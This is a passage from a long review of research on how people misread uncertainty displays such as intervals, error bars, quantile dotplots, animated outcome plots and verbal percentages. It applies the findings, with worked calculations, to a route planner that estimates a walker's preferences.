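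Being good with numbers didn't keep people from misreading intervals. With the 95% interval, a flat curve fitted 52% of the students with the highest mathematics scores and 35% of those with the lowest. Joslyn and Savelli cite an experiment by Tak and colleagues that found the opposite pattern. Most people who saw pictures of intervals imagined roughly a bell curve, and those with low numeracy imagined a flatter one. Such conflicts are common in the field, and Mason, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation*, blame many of them on researchers' failure to agree about what uncertainty is and what it means to show it. These two results may also differ because one experiment used sentences and the other used pictures. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, likewise found substantial variation in the curves people imagined for a range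 of numbers.

Some of that variation reflects what readers want to believe. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's motivations and worldviews affected how they pictured the probabilities within an ambiguous range. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. Readers may be especially prone to this when the range describes their own character. For example, a walker who likes to think of themselves as unhurried could read "1 to 11" as 9.

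People also tend to judge a forecast by whether the outcome falls within its range. Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told 248 people about two geologists who had predicted how far a flood would spread. One gave a 50% chance of 4 to 7 km, and the other a 90% chance of 2 to 9 km. These forecasts are compatible, since both could come from the same probability distribution. Participants then learned that the flood had spread 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, all outside the narrow range but within the wide one, and rated each forecast from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct). The wide forecast averaged 6.06 and the narrow one 3.17, even though a 50% interval should miss half the time. In a similar experiment about lava, people rated a wide forecast about as correct when the lava stopped exactly at the forecast's upper limit as when it stopped well inside the range.

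These results suggest a tradeoff between narrow and wide intervals. A 50% interval for the walker, from 4 to 8 minutes, gives a better idea of where the value probably is, but people may well think it's wrong whenever they notice an exception. A 90% interval will seem right more often, but more readers will treat 1, 6 and 11 minutes as equally likely. Giving both ranges might help, though none of these experiments tested that.

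Another option is to give the best guess as well as the range. In *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty*, Garro, Wisbar and colleagues (2026) report that one journalist at their workshop recommended writing the average first and the range in brackets, which here would give "about 6 minutes (1 to 11)". In the lava experiment, however, stating the most likely distance made no significant difference to how people rated the forecasts. Some forecasting researchers advise against emphasising the middle value, because doing so can draw attention away from the uncertainty.

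Designers can also remove or soften one end of an interval. A one-sided statement, such as "there's a 90% chance that your limit is above 2 minutes", has no upper end to misread. Joslyn and Savelli describe an experiment on catching buses in which one group saw such a sentence, which gave about an 85% chance that the bus would arrive in 7 minutes or later. Groups told about the uncertainty made better decisions than the group shown only a single arrival time, and at some probability levels the sentence did as well as the best graphs. The experiment measured decisions, so it doesn't show whether readers treated the 7 minutes as a hard limit. Teigen and colleagues found that wording affects whether readers do this. When a forecast said its upper value "can" occur, people accepted outcomes both below and above that value as consistent with the forecast.

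Readers may also mistake the ends of an interval for the lowest and highest possible values. *Improving the visual communication of environmental model projections* describes an online survey in which one chart had error bars, the thin lines that show uncertainty around a point. The bars were based on the standard deviation, so they didn't reach the minimum and maximum. Fewer than 10% of participants recognised that they couldn't estimate those two values accurately from the chart, and participants' confidence remained fairly high. For the walker, such a bar would run only from 3 to 9 minutes. Correll and Harrison (2025), in *A Priest, a Rabbi, and an Atheist Walk Into an Error Bar*, complain that even scientific papers habitually omit details such as what their error bars represent.

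### Bars that make low values look likelier

Many charts show an average as a solid bar rising from zero, with an error bar at its tip. If the curve is symmetrical, values equally far above and below the average are equally likely. But people tend to think that values inside the solid bar are more likely than those just beyond it. This is called within-the-bar bias, and Newman and Scholl identified it in 2012. If the planner drew the walker's value as a solid bar from 0 to 6 minutes, the walker would probably think 4 minutes more likely than 8, although both are equally likely.

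One possible explanation for within-the-bar bias is that some viewers mistake the bar's tip for a maximum. *The Uniformity Fallacy* describes an experiment in which people drew the data they thought lay behind a bar chart of averages. One in five treated the average, shown by the bar's tip, as the outer limit of the data. In a later study, one in three people drew the data as spread about evenly over its range, so the flat curve appears here too. But mistaking the tip for a maximum can't fully explain the bias, because Reimann, in *Perception of means in bar charts*, found the bias even without that mistake.

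The remedy is to show confidence without a solid bar. In *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, Correll and Gleicher (2014) tested alternatives that look the same above and below the average. They recommended gradient plots, which fade as values become less likely, and violin plots, which narrow instead.

### Width and colour read as strength

The length of an interval shows how uncertain an estimate is, but readers may take it as the size or importance of the thing being estimated. The best-known example is the cone on American hurricane maps, which shows where the centre of the storm may go. The cone widens because predictions further ahead are less certain, but many people think it shows the storm growing.

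Ruginski and colleagues (2016) compared several versions of the cone with a single track and with a bundle of possible tracks. Joslyn and Savelli report that people in this study who saw the displays of uncertainty inferred that the damage would increase over time, while those who saw the single track did not. Bundles of tracks reduce the impression of a growing storm, but in a later experiment by Padilla and colleagues, people expected more damage at a location if one of the lines happened to cross it, although the lines were just a sample of possible paths. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) showed more generally that the most eye-catching parts of these displays can influence how novices interpret them.

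Colour causes similar mistakes, even among experts. Joslyn and Savelli cite a study of professional weather forecasters who saw a map on which deeper red meant a higher probability of rain. A third of them thought the deeper red meant more rain.

A preference profile could easily produce the same error. Suppose the planner's estimate of what quiet is worth to the walker is fairly precise, between 5 and 7 minutes, but its estimate for greenery ranges from −5 to 9. The bar for greenery would be seven times as long. A walker who reads length as importance would conclude that greenery matters more, although the planner's best estimate for it is only 2 minutes. Showing surer film predictions in stronger colours could likewise encourage people to read "sure" as "you'll love it".

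Explanatory text has helped people read the cone. Boone and colleagues told some participants that its width "tells you nothing about the size or intensity of the storm", and fewer of them thought it did. The sentence addresses the specific mistake instead of just defining the cone, which may be why it worked when the key to the temperature bracket did not. But it only reduced the error. Padilla, Kay and Hullman (2020) warn in *Uncertainty Visualization* that mistakes about intervals can persist even after extensive instructions.

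### Location circles and pairs of preferences

The most familiar two-dimensional region is the circle around the blue dot on a phone's map. The phone is more likely to be at a point near the centre than at one further out, and it may be outside the circle. *Where Are You?* (Hegarty and colleagues, 2016) found that people who saw one such circle assumed they were at its centre. When people saw two circles for the same location, their most common strategy was to combine them, giving more weight to the more certain one. Lay users therefore have some good intuitions about these displays.

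The edge of a circle can still mislead people. McKenzie and colleagues (2016) found that people judging the uncertain position of a point were more likely to rely only on whether something was inside or outside the border when it was crisp than when it was faded. Faded ends didn't help with the temperature bracket, but there the problem was that people didn't realise the bracket showed uncertainty. Fading seems more useful once readers know that the graphic shows uncertainty.

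A credible region for two preference weights is like the location circle on a phone map, except that its axes are amounts of preference and its shape matters more. Suppose the planner learns separate weights for quiet and greenery, each with a mean of 3 minutes and a standard deviation of 3 minutes, and the weights have a correlation of −0.9. If one weight is higher than expected, the other is probably lower. This could happen if the quiet routes that the walker accepted were also the green ones. The walker's choices would then show what the two features are worth together, but not how much each is worth separately.

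The standard deviation of the total is

√(3² + 3² + 2 × (−0.9) × 3 × 3) = √1.8 ≈ 1.34 minutes

and a 90% credible interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

| What the planner estimates | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|
| Value of quiet alone | −2 to 8 minutes |
| Value of greenery alone | −2 to 8 minutes |
| Value of both together | 3.8 to 8.2 minutes |
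| Value of quiet minus value of greenery | −9.6 to 9.6 minutes |
| Value of greenery, if quiet is worth exactly 5 | −1.0 to 3.4 minutes |

Under the planner's model, it is fairly certain that the walker would go several minutes out of their way for a route that is both quiet and green. But if the profile shows only the first two intervals, the walker will reasonably think that the planner has learned almost nothing, and may wonder why the intervals allow for them enjoying traffic noise. The two intervals also make some extremely unlikely combinations look reasonable. A value of 8 for both is at the edge of each range, but their total of 16 is more than seven standard deviations from the expected total.

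On a graph, the credible region would be a thin, tilted ellipse, which contains the missing information but is hard for a lay user to interpret. A sentence may be easier to understand: "You'll probably walk about 6 extra minutes for a quiet, green route, but we can't tell yet which of the two you care about." It also shows the walker what to tell the planner. As the last row of the table shows, learning the value of quiet would more than halve the width of the range for greenery.

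People also have difficulty comparing preferences shown as separate intervals. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) showed 96 people the average amounts of two chemicals in vials of seawater, with bars covering 95% of the measurements, and asked how often a vial would contain more of the second chemical than the first. The correct answer was about 75%, but more than half the viewers answered roughly 50 percentage points too low.

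Even an expert may be unable to work out from two intervals how likely it is that a person values one feature more than another, because the intervals don't show how the two weights are correlated. Suppose the walker's weight on quiet has a mean of 6 and the weight on greenery has a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 3. Their 90% intervals run from 1 to 11 and from −2 to 8, whatever the correlation. The chance that the walker values quiet more is 76% if the weights are independent, 70% if their correlation is −0.9, and 99% if it is 0.9. A designer who wants to tell the walker which feature matters more should therefore calculate and state that probability.

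If a long profile shows ten independent 90% intervals, on average one will miss the true value even if the system is perfectly calibrated, and the chance that all ten are right is 35% (0.9^10). People judge anything outside a range as a mistake, so a user who notices one miss may distrust the other nine intervals. Raising the chance that all ten are right to 90% would require 99% intervals. For the walker's original value, that interval would run from about −2 to 14 minutes, which is almost useless. A note such as "expect about one of these ten to be wrong" would avoid widening the intervals, although none of the studies here tested one.

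### Certainty about the average read as certainty about the next occasion

An interval can describe how well someone knows an average, or how much individual outcomes vary around it. More data narrows the first kind but not the second, because it doesn't make the outcomes more alike.

*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) compared two kinds of chart. Compared with people who saw intervals for individual outcomes, people who saw 95% confidence intervals for the averages overestimated the effect of a treatment and were willing to pay more for it. They also underestimated how much individual outcomes varied.

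The walker could make this mistake after using the planner for a long time. Once the standard deviation of the posterior has fallen to half a minute, the 90% interval runs from 5.2 to 6.8 minutes. Under the earlier choice rule, the walker still has about a 62% chance of accepting a 5-minute detour and a 38% chance of accepting a 7-minute one, which are the figures needed when deciding about tonight. From the interval alone, the walker could easily conclude that they would almost always accept the 5-minute detour and almost always refuse the 7-minute one.

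### What the percentage on a confidence interval means

Trained researchers also have trouble with intervals. In *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars*, Belia and colleagues (2005) asked researchers who had published journal articles to move one of two averages on a chart until the difference between them was just statistically significant. The 473 responses suggested that many seriously misunderstood how error bars relate to significance. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* cites later studies in which conventional displays, such as 95% confidence intervals, misled experts as well as the public.

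People have particular trouble with the formal definition, in which the 95% describes the procedure and not any one interval. In *Robust Misinterpretation of Confidence Intervals* (2014), Hoekstra and colleagues gave 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology six statements about one interval, including that there was a 95% chance it contained the true average. Hoekstra and colleagues considered all six false, but both groups endorsed more than three on average.

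García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016) objected that this design alone could have produced the result. All six statements in the questionnaire were meant to be false, and people couldn't skip items they were unsure of. They also argued that some of the statements are acceptable under another interpretation of confidence intervals. When they repeated the study with two correct statements added, first-year students endorsed correct and incorrect ones equally often. Master's students favoured the correct ones once the researchers removed answers the students would have preferred to skip. The original percentages may therefore overstate how many trained people hold a false belief, because some may have been guessing.

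Misreading the interval can still matter. In the submarine example, the confidence interval is narrowest when the bubbles provide the least information, so a reader who takes a narrow interval as a sign of precise knowledge would be most confident in those cases.

A system that models preferences can avoid this problem by showing credible intervals, because the natural reading of a credible interval is correct. Lay users don't need to understand the theory behind them. Joslyn and Savelli report that most people couldn't accurately explain a temperature interval in their own words, yet those who saw one still made better decisions about when to issue a freeze warning.

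### Marking weak evidence

An interval includes only the uncertainty that the model can calculate. A forecaster may also distrust the model itself, for example because it leaves out something important. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) found that people can use both kinds of information when deciding how to prepare for cold nights. They were more cautious when the possible temperatures varied more and when they learned that the forecasters were less confident, though the variation had the larger effect.

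In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) tested how to add such a mark to an interval. In three experiments, more than 900 members of the public played the operator of an electrical circuit in an area at risk of wildfire. They saw wind speed forecasts with 50% intervals and decided whether to switch off the circuit in case the wind exceeded 50 miles per hour. They earned 5 cents for each correct decision, paid 2 cents whenever they switched off, and lost 10 cents if they left the circuit on and the wind exceeded the limit. With those payments, switching off is worthwhile when the chance of exceeding the limit is above 35%.

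In the first experiment, a caption stating that the forecasters had low confidence made people less inclined to follow the forecast, whichever action it favoured, rather than simply more cautious. More people switched off than without a caption when the chance of crossing was 25%, but fewer did when it was 50% or 75%. A caption stating high confidence made little difference at most levels of risk.

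The other two experiments replaced or supplemented the words with visual marks. Traffic-light colours had much the same effect as text, both as icons below the chart and on the interval itself, and so did blurred icons and transparent intervals. But people strongly associated the colours with danger, which would be inappropriate for describing someone's taste in streets. A "medium" level had no consistent effect compared with "high", so two levels may be enough.

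Blurring the interval to show low confidence would also have made the range look wider, so Fygenson and colleagues drew a grey fog around it instead and made the fog darker when confidence was lower. People rated the fog less intuitive as a sign of uncertainty than the blurred icons, and more suggestive of danger. At low levels of risk, it also increased the difference between decisions made with high and low confidence. A short caption avoids these side effects.

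The walker's caption should add something that the range doesn't already reflect. The planner's interval is wide partly because it is based on few choices, so adding "low confidence: only four choices" could lead the walker to count the same doubt twice. A caption is more useful for problems that the model doesn't account for. If the planner only has data from weekday mornings, "we've never seen you walk at a weekend" would warn the walker about a gap that the range from 1 to 11 minutes doesn't reflect.

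## Dots, sampled outcomes and interactive displays

Some newer displays show individual cases that people can count or watch, whereas an interval shows only its two ends. A quantile dotplot draws a distribution as a small number of dots, each representing an equal share of the probability. A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one outcome drawn at random from the distribution. The main experiments on these displays used bus times, seawater and café queues, and none tested people's beliefs about their own preferences.

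### Twenty dots for the walker

To show the walker's posterior as 20 dots, the planner cuts the bell curve into 20 slices that each hold 5% of the probability and places one dot in the middle of each slice. The lowest slice covers the first 5%, so its dot goes at the point with 2.5% of the probability below it. The other dots go at 7.5%, 12.5% and so on, up to 97.5%. Statisticians call these points quantiles.

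On a bell curve, the 2.5% quantile is 1.96 standard deviations below the mean. For the walker that is 6 − 1.96 × 3, or about 0.1 minutes. The next five dots go at 1.7, 2.5, 3.2, 3.7 and 4.2 minutes, and the last goes at 11.9. Stacking neighbouring dots together gives this picture:

| Walker's value | Dots |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 minutes | ●● |
| 2 to 4 minutes | ●●● |
| 4 to 6 minutes | ●●●●● |
| 6 to 8 minutes | ●●●●● |
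| 8 to 10 minutes | ●●● |
| 10 to 12 minutes | ●● |

To find the chance that the value is above 4 minutes, a reader can count 15 dots out of 20, or notice that only five are below, and get 75%, which matches the planner's figure. The dots also show a 5 in 20 chance that the value is above 8 minutes, which a reader couldn't work out from "1 to 11 minutes" without knowing the shape of the curve. Many readers of intervals miss that middle values are more likely than extreme ones, and the dots show this too.

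Kay and colleagues introduced the quantile dotplot in 2016 for bus arrival times. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) report in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* that people's probability estimates had 1.15 times lower variance with dotplots than with the other plots in that study, such as smooth density curves. This small gain disappeared when the researchers put more dots on a small screen.

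A plot with few dots doesn't show rare outcomes. The planner gives about a 2% chance that the walker's value is above 12 minutes, but none of the 20 dots is in that range. A 50-dot plot would have one there, but users would have more dots to count.

Dotplots also need to be explained. In the first pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people were unfamiliar with them and thought they looked fuzzier than density curves. In the second pilot, the researchers explained the dots, and people then ranked dotplots as more concrete than density curves.

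For the walker, that explanation would have to make clear that each of the 20 dots is a possible lasting value. Otherwise, the walker could easily take the dots as 20 walks and conclude that they would accept a 4-minute detour on 15 of them, when the planner's prediction for a single walk is only 67%. To show that prediction, the planner would have to add the walker's inconsistency before placing the dots, which would spread them out and leave 13 above 4 minutes.

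### A route in every frame

A hypothetical outcome plot can show the same belief as a series of frames, each showing one route. Suppose tonight's choice is between the main road and a quiet route that takes 4 minutes longer. For each frame, the planner draws a random value from the posterior. If the first draw is 7.2 minutes, the first frame shows the quiet route, because 7.2 is more than 4. If the next draw is 2.9, the second frame shows the main road. Over many frames, about 75% show the quiet route. To animate tonight's likely choice instead, the planner would add a second random step that follows the choice rule. A draw of 7.2 would then produce the quiet route 83% of the time, and the quiet route's overall share of frames would fall to 67%.

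The viewer needs no statistical vocabulary but has to keep watching. At 400 milliseconds a frame, 20 frames take 8 seconds. The standard deviation of the share a viewer sees is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of frames. With p at 75%, 95% of viewers who watch 20 frames will see a share within about 19 percentage points of the truth. Halving that error takes four times as many frames, or 32 seconds. A dotplot avoids this sampling error because the planner places the dots at fixed quantiles rather than at random.

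Random draws are also bad at showing rare outcomes. About 63% of viewers who watch 20 frames will see no value above 12 minutes. Not seeing an outcome also tells viewers little about how rare it is. *A General Approach to Visualizing Uncertainty in Statistical Graphics* (Petek, Nabergoj and Štrumbelj, 2025) calculates that someone who sees an outcome in none of 19 samples can be 95% sure only that its chance is below about 9.5%.

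Petek and colleagues propose a still picture made from many sampled images, in which the darkness of each point is its average across the samples. On the walker's map, the quiet route would be about three times as dark as the main road. Viewers don't have to wait for the picture, but they can no longer count the cases.

Animation has a clearer advantage when a profile has several weights. Each frame shows values for all the weights sampled together, so if the weights for quiet and greenery have a strong negative correlation, viewers will see one bar rise as the other falls. They couldn't see this correlation in two separate dotplots or two intervals. But ten bars changing at once could be very hard to follow.

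A single dotplot of the difference between the weights is a simpler way to answer a specific question, such as whether quiet matters more than greenery. For the earlier walker, the weights on quiet and greenery have means of 6 and 3, and both have standard deviations of 3. If the two weights are independent, quiet has the larger weight in 15 of the 20 dots. If their correlation is 0.9, quiet has the larger weight in all 20.

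### Animated outcomes against error bars

The seawater experiment in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* had 288 participants, 96 for each of three displays. One group saw error bars and another saw violin plots, whose width shows how common each value is. The third saw an animation in which each frame showed the measurements from one vial. Participants estimated how often a vial would contain more of chemical B than of chemical A, or more of B than of both A and C, and earned a bonus for correct answers. The table gives their average errors in percentage points.

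| Question | Correct answer | Animation | Violin plots | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B above A | 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| B above A | 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 |
| B above A | 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| B above A, correlated | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| B above A and C | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 |

People answered much more accurately with the animation than with the other two displays, but partly because they did so badly with those. Answering 50% every time would have been off by 9, 26, 46, 35 and 16 points, which is closer than people got with error bars on every question. Hullman and colleagues suspected a fault in their instructions, but found no obvious pattern in the mistakes. They suggest that many people had no idea how to make a good guess, and that some may have answered an easier question, such as how far apart the averages were. The animation may have helped by making the question clear, since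 viewers only had to notice which bar was higher in each frame.

With a single chemical, the three displays were about equally good for most questions. The animation was worse for estimating an average when the measurements varied widely. People missed by 9.6 parts per million with the animation, compared with 2.1 with error bars, which mark the average. The median viewer saw 89 frames per screen, or about 36 seconds of animation, which is a long time to spend on a route suggestion.

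### Catching the bus

Fernandes and colleagues scored decisions in the bus experiment mentioned above, because reading a probability correctly is only useful if it leads to a better choice. They analysed data from 408 people, each of whom saw one of ten displays and decided in each of 40 rounds when to go to the bus stop. The displays included a single arrival time, sentences, an interval, a density curve, and dotplots with 20 or 50 dots.

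People earned coins, which the researchers converted into money. In one scenario, they gained 8 coins for each minute at home watching television and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the bus stop. To avoid rewarding luck, the researchers scored each decision by averaging its payoff over all possible bus arrival times, weighted by probability, and dividing that average by the payoff of the best possible decision.

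With 50 dots, people's decisions reached 97% of the optimum on average, 5 percentage points more than with a single arrival time (credible interval 2 to 8 points). Decisions with 50 dots were also the most consistent. The researchers' model predicted that, by the last round, more than 95% of them would reach at least 80% of the optimum.

A less familiar display, a falling curve that shows the chance that the bus has not yet come by each minute, did nearly as well. Earlier researchers had thought such curves might confuse the public. For the walker, the equivalent curve would show the chance that their value exceeds each length of detour: 91% at 2 minutes, 75% at 4, 50% at 6 and 25% at 8.

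The results for text were uneven. A sentence saying that the bus had a 99% chance of arriving after a given time was about as good on average as 20 dots, though people's decisions varied more. A 60% version also did well, but people who saw an 85% version hardly improved over the 40 rounds. Fernandes and colleagues think sentences are less reliable because each gives only one threshold, and the most useful threshold depends on what is at stake. Similarly, "There's a 90% chance that your limit is above 2 minutes" helps a walker decide whether to take a 2-minute detour, but not a 4-minute one.

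### Why good reading doesn't guarantee good decisions

Viewers may ignore the spread when the averages are easy to see. Kale, Kay and Hullman tested this in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) with intervals, animated outcomes, density curves and 20-dot plots, each with and without a line marking the average. Adding the line slightly biased both estimates and decisions. If a profile marks averages of 6 for quiet and 3 for greenery, the gap looks the same whether quiet is 76% likely or almost certain to matter more. But the effect may depend on the task, because people in the pilot of the bus experiment did about equally well with and without the most likely arrival time.

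People can also read a probability correctly and still combine it badly with what they stand to gain. In *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms*, Kayongo, Hullman and Hartline (2025) asked people to sell an item that had cost them 85 coins. The lower of two bids won and the seller received that amount, so the expected profit was the bid minus 85, multiplied by the chance of winning. If a bid of 90 would win 90% of the time and a bid of 105 would win half the time, the expected profit is 4.5 coins for the lower bid and 10 for the higher one. The lower bid may well look more attractive, though, because it is more likely to win.

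One group saw the chance of winning with each bid, and two others saw the expected profit. The first group bid worst, probably because they had to calculate expected profit themselves. But even with the better displays, people bid too close to their costs, and several said they preferred to win. In a follow-up study, training improved the bids when outcomes were certain, but the improvement disappeared when outcomes were uncertain again. This suggests people bid this way more because they like sure wins than because they misread the charts.

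This matters to a system that learns from choices. Kayongo and colleagues also tried to infer each seller's cost from their bids, much as the planner infers how much the walker values quiet. Their estimates had large errors when they assumed that people bid optimally. Allowing for imprecise choices and a preference for certainty cut the mean squared error roughly tenfold. Similarly, a walker might refuse a detour because the display made it look risky. If the planner then treats the refusal as ordinary evidence of how much they value quiet, the display will distort what it learns.

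### How much a display could add

Before comparing displays, researchers can calculate how much any display could improve a decision. Kayongo and colleagues used a benchmark from a 2023 paper by Wu and others (not the team that tested language-model recommenders) to set their payments. The benchmark compares two ideal decision-makers who both know the payoffs and how often each situation occurs, but only one sees the display. The difference between their average earnings is the most the display can add.

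For example, suppose a quiet walk is worth 1 point if it suits the walker and −1 if it doesn't, and the main road is always worth 0. On half of all evenings the quiet route has an 80% chance of suiting them, and on the other half a 40% chance. Someone who can't tell the evenings apart should always take the quiet route, which suits them 60% of the time and earns an average of 0.2 points per walk. Someone with an accurate display should take it only on the better evenings and will average 0.3 points. The display can therefore add at most 0.1 points. If people who see a dotplot average 0.25, they have gained half of what was possible.

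If the 40% were 60% instead, both ideal decision-makers would take the quiet route every evening, so the display would add nothing to their earnings, however well people read it. An experiment with payoffs like these would find no difference between an excellent display and a useless one.

The bus results look better when viewed this way. People who saw only a single arrival time already reached about 92% of the optimum, so displaying uncertainty could add at most about 8 percentage points, and a 50-dot display added 5. The comparison is rough because its baseline is what people did without the display, not what an ideal decision-maker would have done without it.

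### Clicking on a model

Any fixed picture leaves some questions unanswered. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions*, Karagappa, Kaur Betz and colleagues (2024) asked 31 people, including staff of local health authorities, to give probabilities based on forecast charts. In about a third of the tasks, people said they lacked the information they needed. The paper's recommendations include making such charts interactive.

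Stein and Williamson tested whether interaction and animation help people understand Bayesian models, using a model of waiting times at cafés. The simplest display was a boxplot for each café, showing the median and the middle half of the values. In the interactive version, people could click on a waiting time at one café and see how the boxes for the others changed. The other two displays were a hypothetical outcome plot and a version of it that played the samples in order of one café's waiting time.

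Clicking would suit a preference profile with correlated weights. In the earlier example, where quiet and greenery each had a mean of 3 minutes and their correlation was −0.9, clicking on 5 minutes for quiet would shrink the range for greenery to less than half its width. The walker would see that answering a question about one weight also narrows the planner's estimate of the other.

Stein and Williamson scored comprehension and decisions separately. For comprehension, they measured how far a person's answer was from the model's with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For a yes-or-no event it is

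penalty = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

where p is the model's probability, q is the person's answer and ln is the natural logarithm. If the model gives 75%, an answer of 55% has a penalty of 0.09 and an answer of 95% has a penalty of 0.23. Both are 20 points off, but the score punishes false certainty more. For decisions, people spread betting chips across the options, and their score was the payoff they could expect under the model. The software converted both kinds of score to a scale from 0 to 10.

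Twenty-two volunteers from a university gave 1,056 answers. Stein and Williamson compared each person's scores on the same question with and without animation, and with and without interaction. For animation, the middle half of the differences ran from −0.38 to 0.84 points for decisions and from −1.36 to 0.85 for comprehension. For interaction, the ranges were −0.92 to 1.33 and −0.69 to 0.85. All four ranges include zero, and Stein and Williamson concluded that neither feature had an effect.

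That conclusion is too strong. The ranges describe how much individual differences varied, not how precisely the study measured the average difference, so a modest average benefit could still exist. But the study gives designers a reason to test an interactive profile before assuming it will help.

### Whether the tests measure the right thing

Mason and colleagues object to how researchers usually evaluate these displays. They think a display of uncertainty should make unreliable patterns hard to see, so that people don't draw conclusions the evidence doesn't support. But in most experiments, people are asked to read off an estimate or its spread. A chart that hides an unreliable pattern can then score poorly because it also makes the values harder to read. They add that very specific questions can confuse people, and give the seawater experiment as an example. They also criticise comparisons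 between displays that differ in several ways at once. If people do better with an animation than with a bar with an interval, the cause could be the movement, the shapes or the information in each display.

Their standard would be useful for preference profiles. Suppose the planner's estimates are 3 minutes for quiet and 2.5 for greenery, independent and each with a standard deviation of 3. Two plain bars would suggest that quiet matters more. In an animation, greenery would be ahead in about 45% of the frames, so viewers would have little reason to conclude that quiet matters more.

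There are also good reasons to ask about probabilities. Hullman and colleagues did so because the answers can be right or wrong, whereas there is no correct level of confidence. A walker deciding whether to follow tonight's suggestion also needs to know how likely it is to suit them. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) made a fairer comparison by redesigning an interval to show exact probabilities, as the dotplot and density curve did. The disagreement is also narrower than it sounds, because in Mason and colleagues' own examples, dotplots and sampled outcomes hide unreliable patterns well, while intervals leave them visible.

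How much people like a display is a weaker guide than either standard. Bus riders in the 2016 study found density curves more attractive than the alternatives, but people in the later experiment made worse decisions with them than with dotplots. *UncertaintyVis* (Zhang, Aurelia and Tang, 2026) is a system that turns text into charts and keeps hedges such as "nearly", for example by giving a bar a wavy top. In a test with 12 people, readers matched charts to the right text 85% of the time and text to the right chart 76% of the time, and three quarters preferred the charts to plain text. With so few people, that preference is weak evidence that charts improve understanding.

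### From buses to tastes

In the bus experiment, people learned after every decision when the bus had come, and with most displays their decisions improved over the 40 rounds. A preference display can't offer the same feedback. A walker can tell whether they enjoyed a detour, but no event reveals the lasting value that the planner's dots represent.

The scoring is harder to transfer as well. Fernandes and colleagues based their coin values on a survey of ten regular bus riders and applied them to everyone, while noting that real riders' priorities are personal. The walker's priorities are what the planner is trying to estimate, so a researcher who fixes the payoffs has assumed the answer. Researchers could assign participants preferences, as the auction assigned everyone a cost of 85 coins, but that would test whether people can read a display about an invented person.

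This difficulty rarely arises even in studies of AI predictions. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) found that information about an AI's uncertainty improved people's decisions, but the tasks came from datasets with known correct answers, such as German credit records. Someone who overrides a well-calibrated forecast in such a task is usually making a mistake, whereas a walker who sees 15 of 20 dots above 4 minutes and still says "no, I hate detours" may be correcting the planner's model of their preferences.

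The frames of an animation would also mean something different from those in the seawater experiment, where each frame showed a vial that people were told scientists had measured. In an animation of the walker's posterior, each frame shows a hypothetical version of the same person, and Hullman and colleagues doubted whether designers could explain such hypothetical draws to a lay audience. A walker who sees the map flicker between two routes might reasonably conclude that the planner treats them as fickle. Animating predicted trips would be easier to explain, because each frame would show a walk they might take tonight, and they could compare the 67% with what they do over the next few weeks.

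## Percentages, counts and verbal hedges

A phone notification or a smart speaker can deliver little more than a sentence, such as "I'm 70% sure you'll like the canal path." The walker doesn't need to learn to read a chart, and in the temperature experiments described earlier, a plain sentence prevented a misreading that persisted through every change to the picture. But the canal path message leaves out what the 70% is a percentage of and how much evidence it is based on.

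The experiments in this section used rain forecasts, health statistics, numbered balls, customer emails, puzzles and chatbots' answers to factual questions. None of them tested people's beliefs about their own preferences.

### Seventy percent of what?

The walker could read the 70% as the share of similar people who liked the path, the share of similar paths the walker has liked, or the strength of the planner's belief. The set of cases a percentage refers to is its reference class. If the planner doesn't state one, the walker has to assume one.

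In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) showed how much people differ in interpreting a percentage. They asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means, and offered three readings. The table also shows what each reading would mean for the canal path.

| Reading | "30% chance of rain tomorrow" | "70% sure you'll like the canal path" |
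|---|---|---|
| Days | It will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow | 70% of suggestions like this one turn out well |
| Time | It will rain for 30% of the time | You'll enjoy 70% of the time you spend on it |
| Region | It will rain in 30% of the area | 70% of the path is pleasant |

Meteorologists mean the first. About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did, and most of the others thought it would rain for 30% of the time. People who choose the time or region reading treat rain as certain and only its extent as in doubt, so they make the deterministic construal error with words instead of pictures.

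People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were slightly more likely to choose the correct interpretation (the correlation was 0.2). Official explanations may have made things worse. The Dutch weather service explained a 30–70% chance both as "possible" and as rain "in some places". When people explained the forecast in their own words, some thought it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

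The misreadings made little difference to one decision. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked what chance of rain would make people take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% for those who chose the days reading, 54% for the time reading and 51% for the region reading. A walker who misunderstands the 70% might likewise make a sensible choice tonight, but would have trouble judging afterwards whether the planner had been right.

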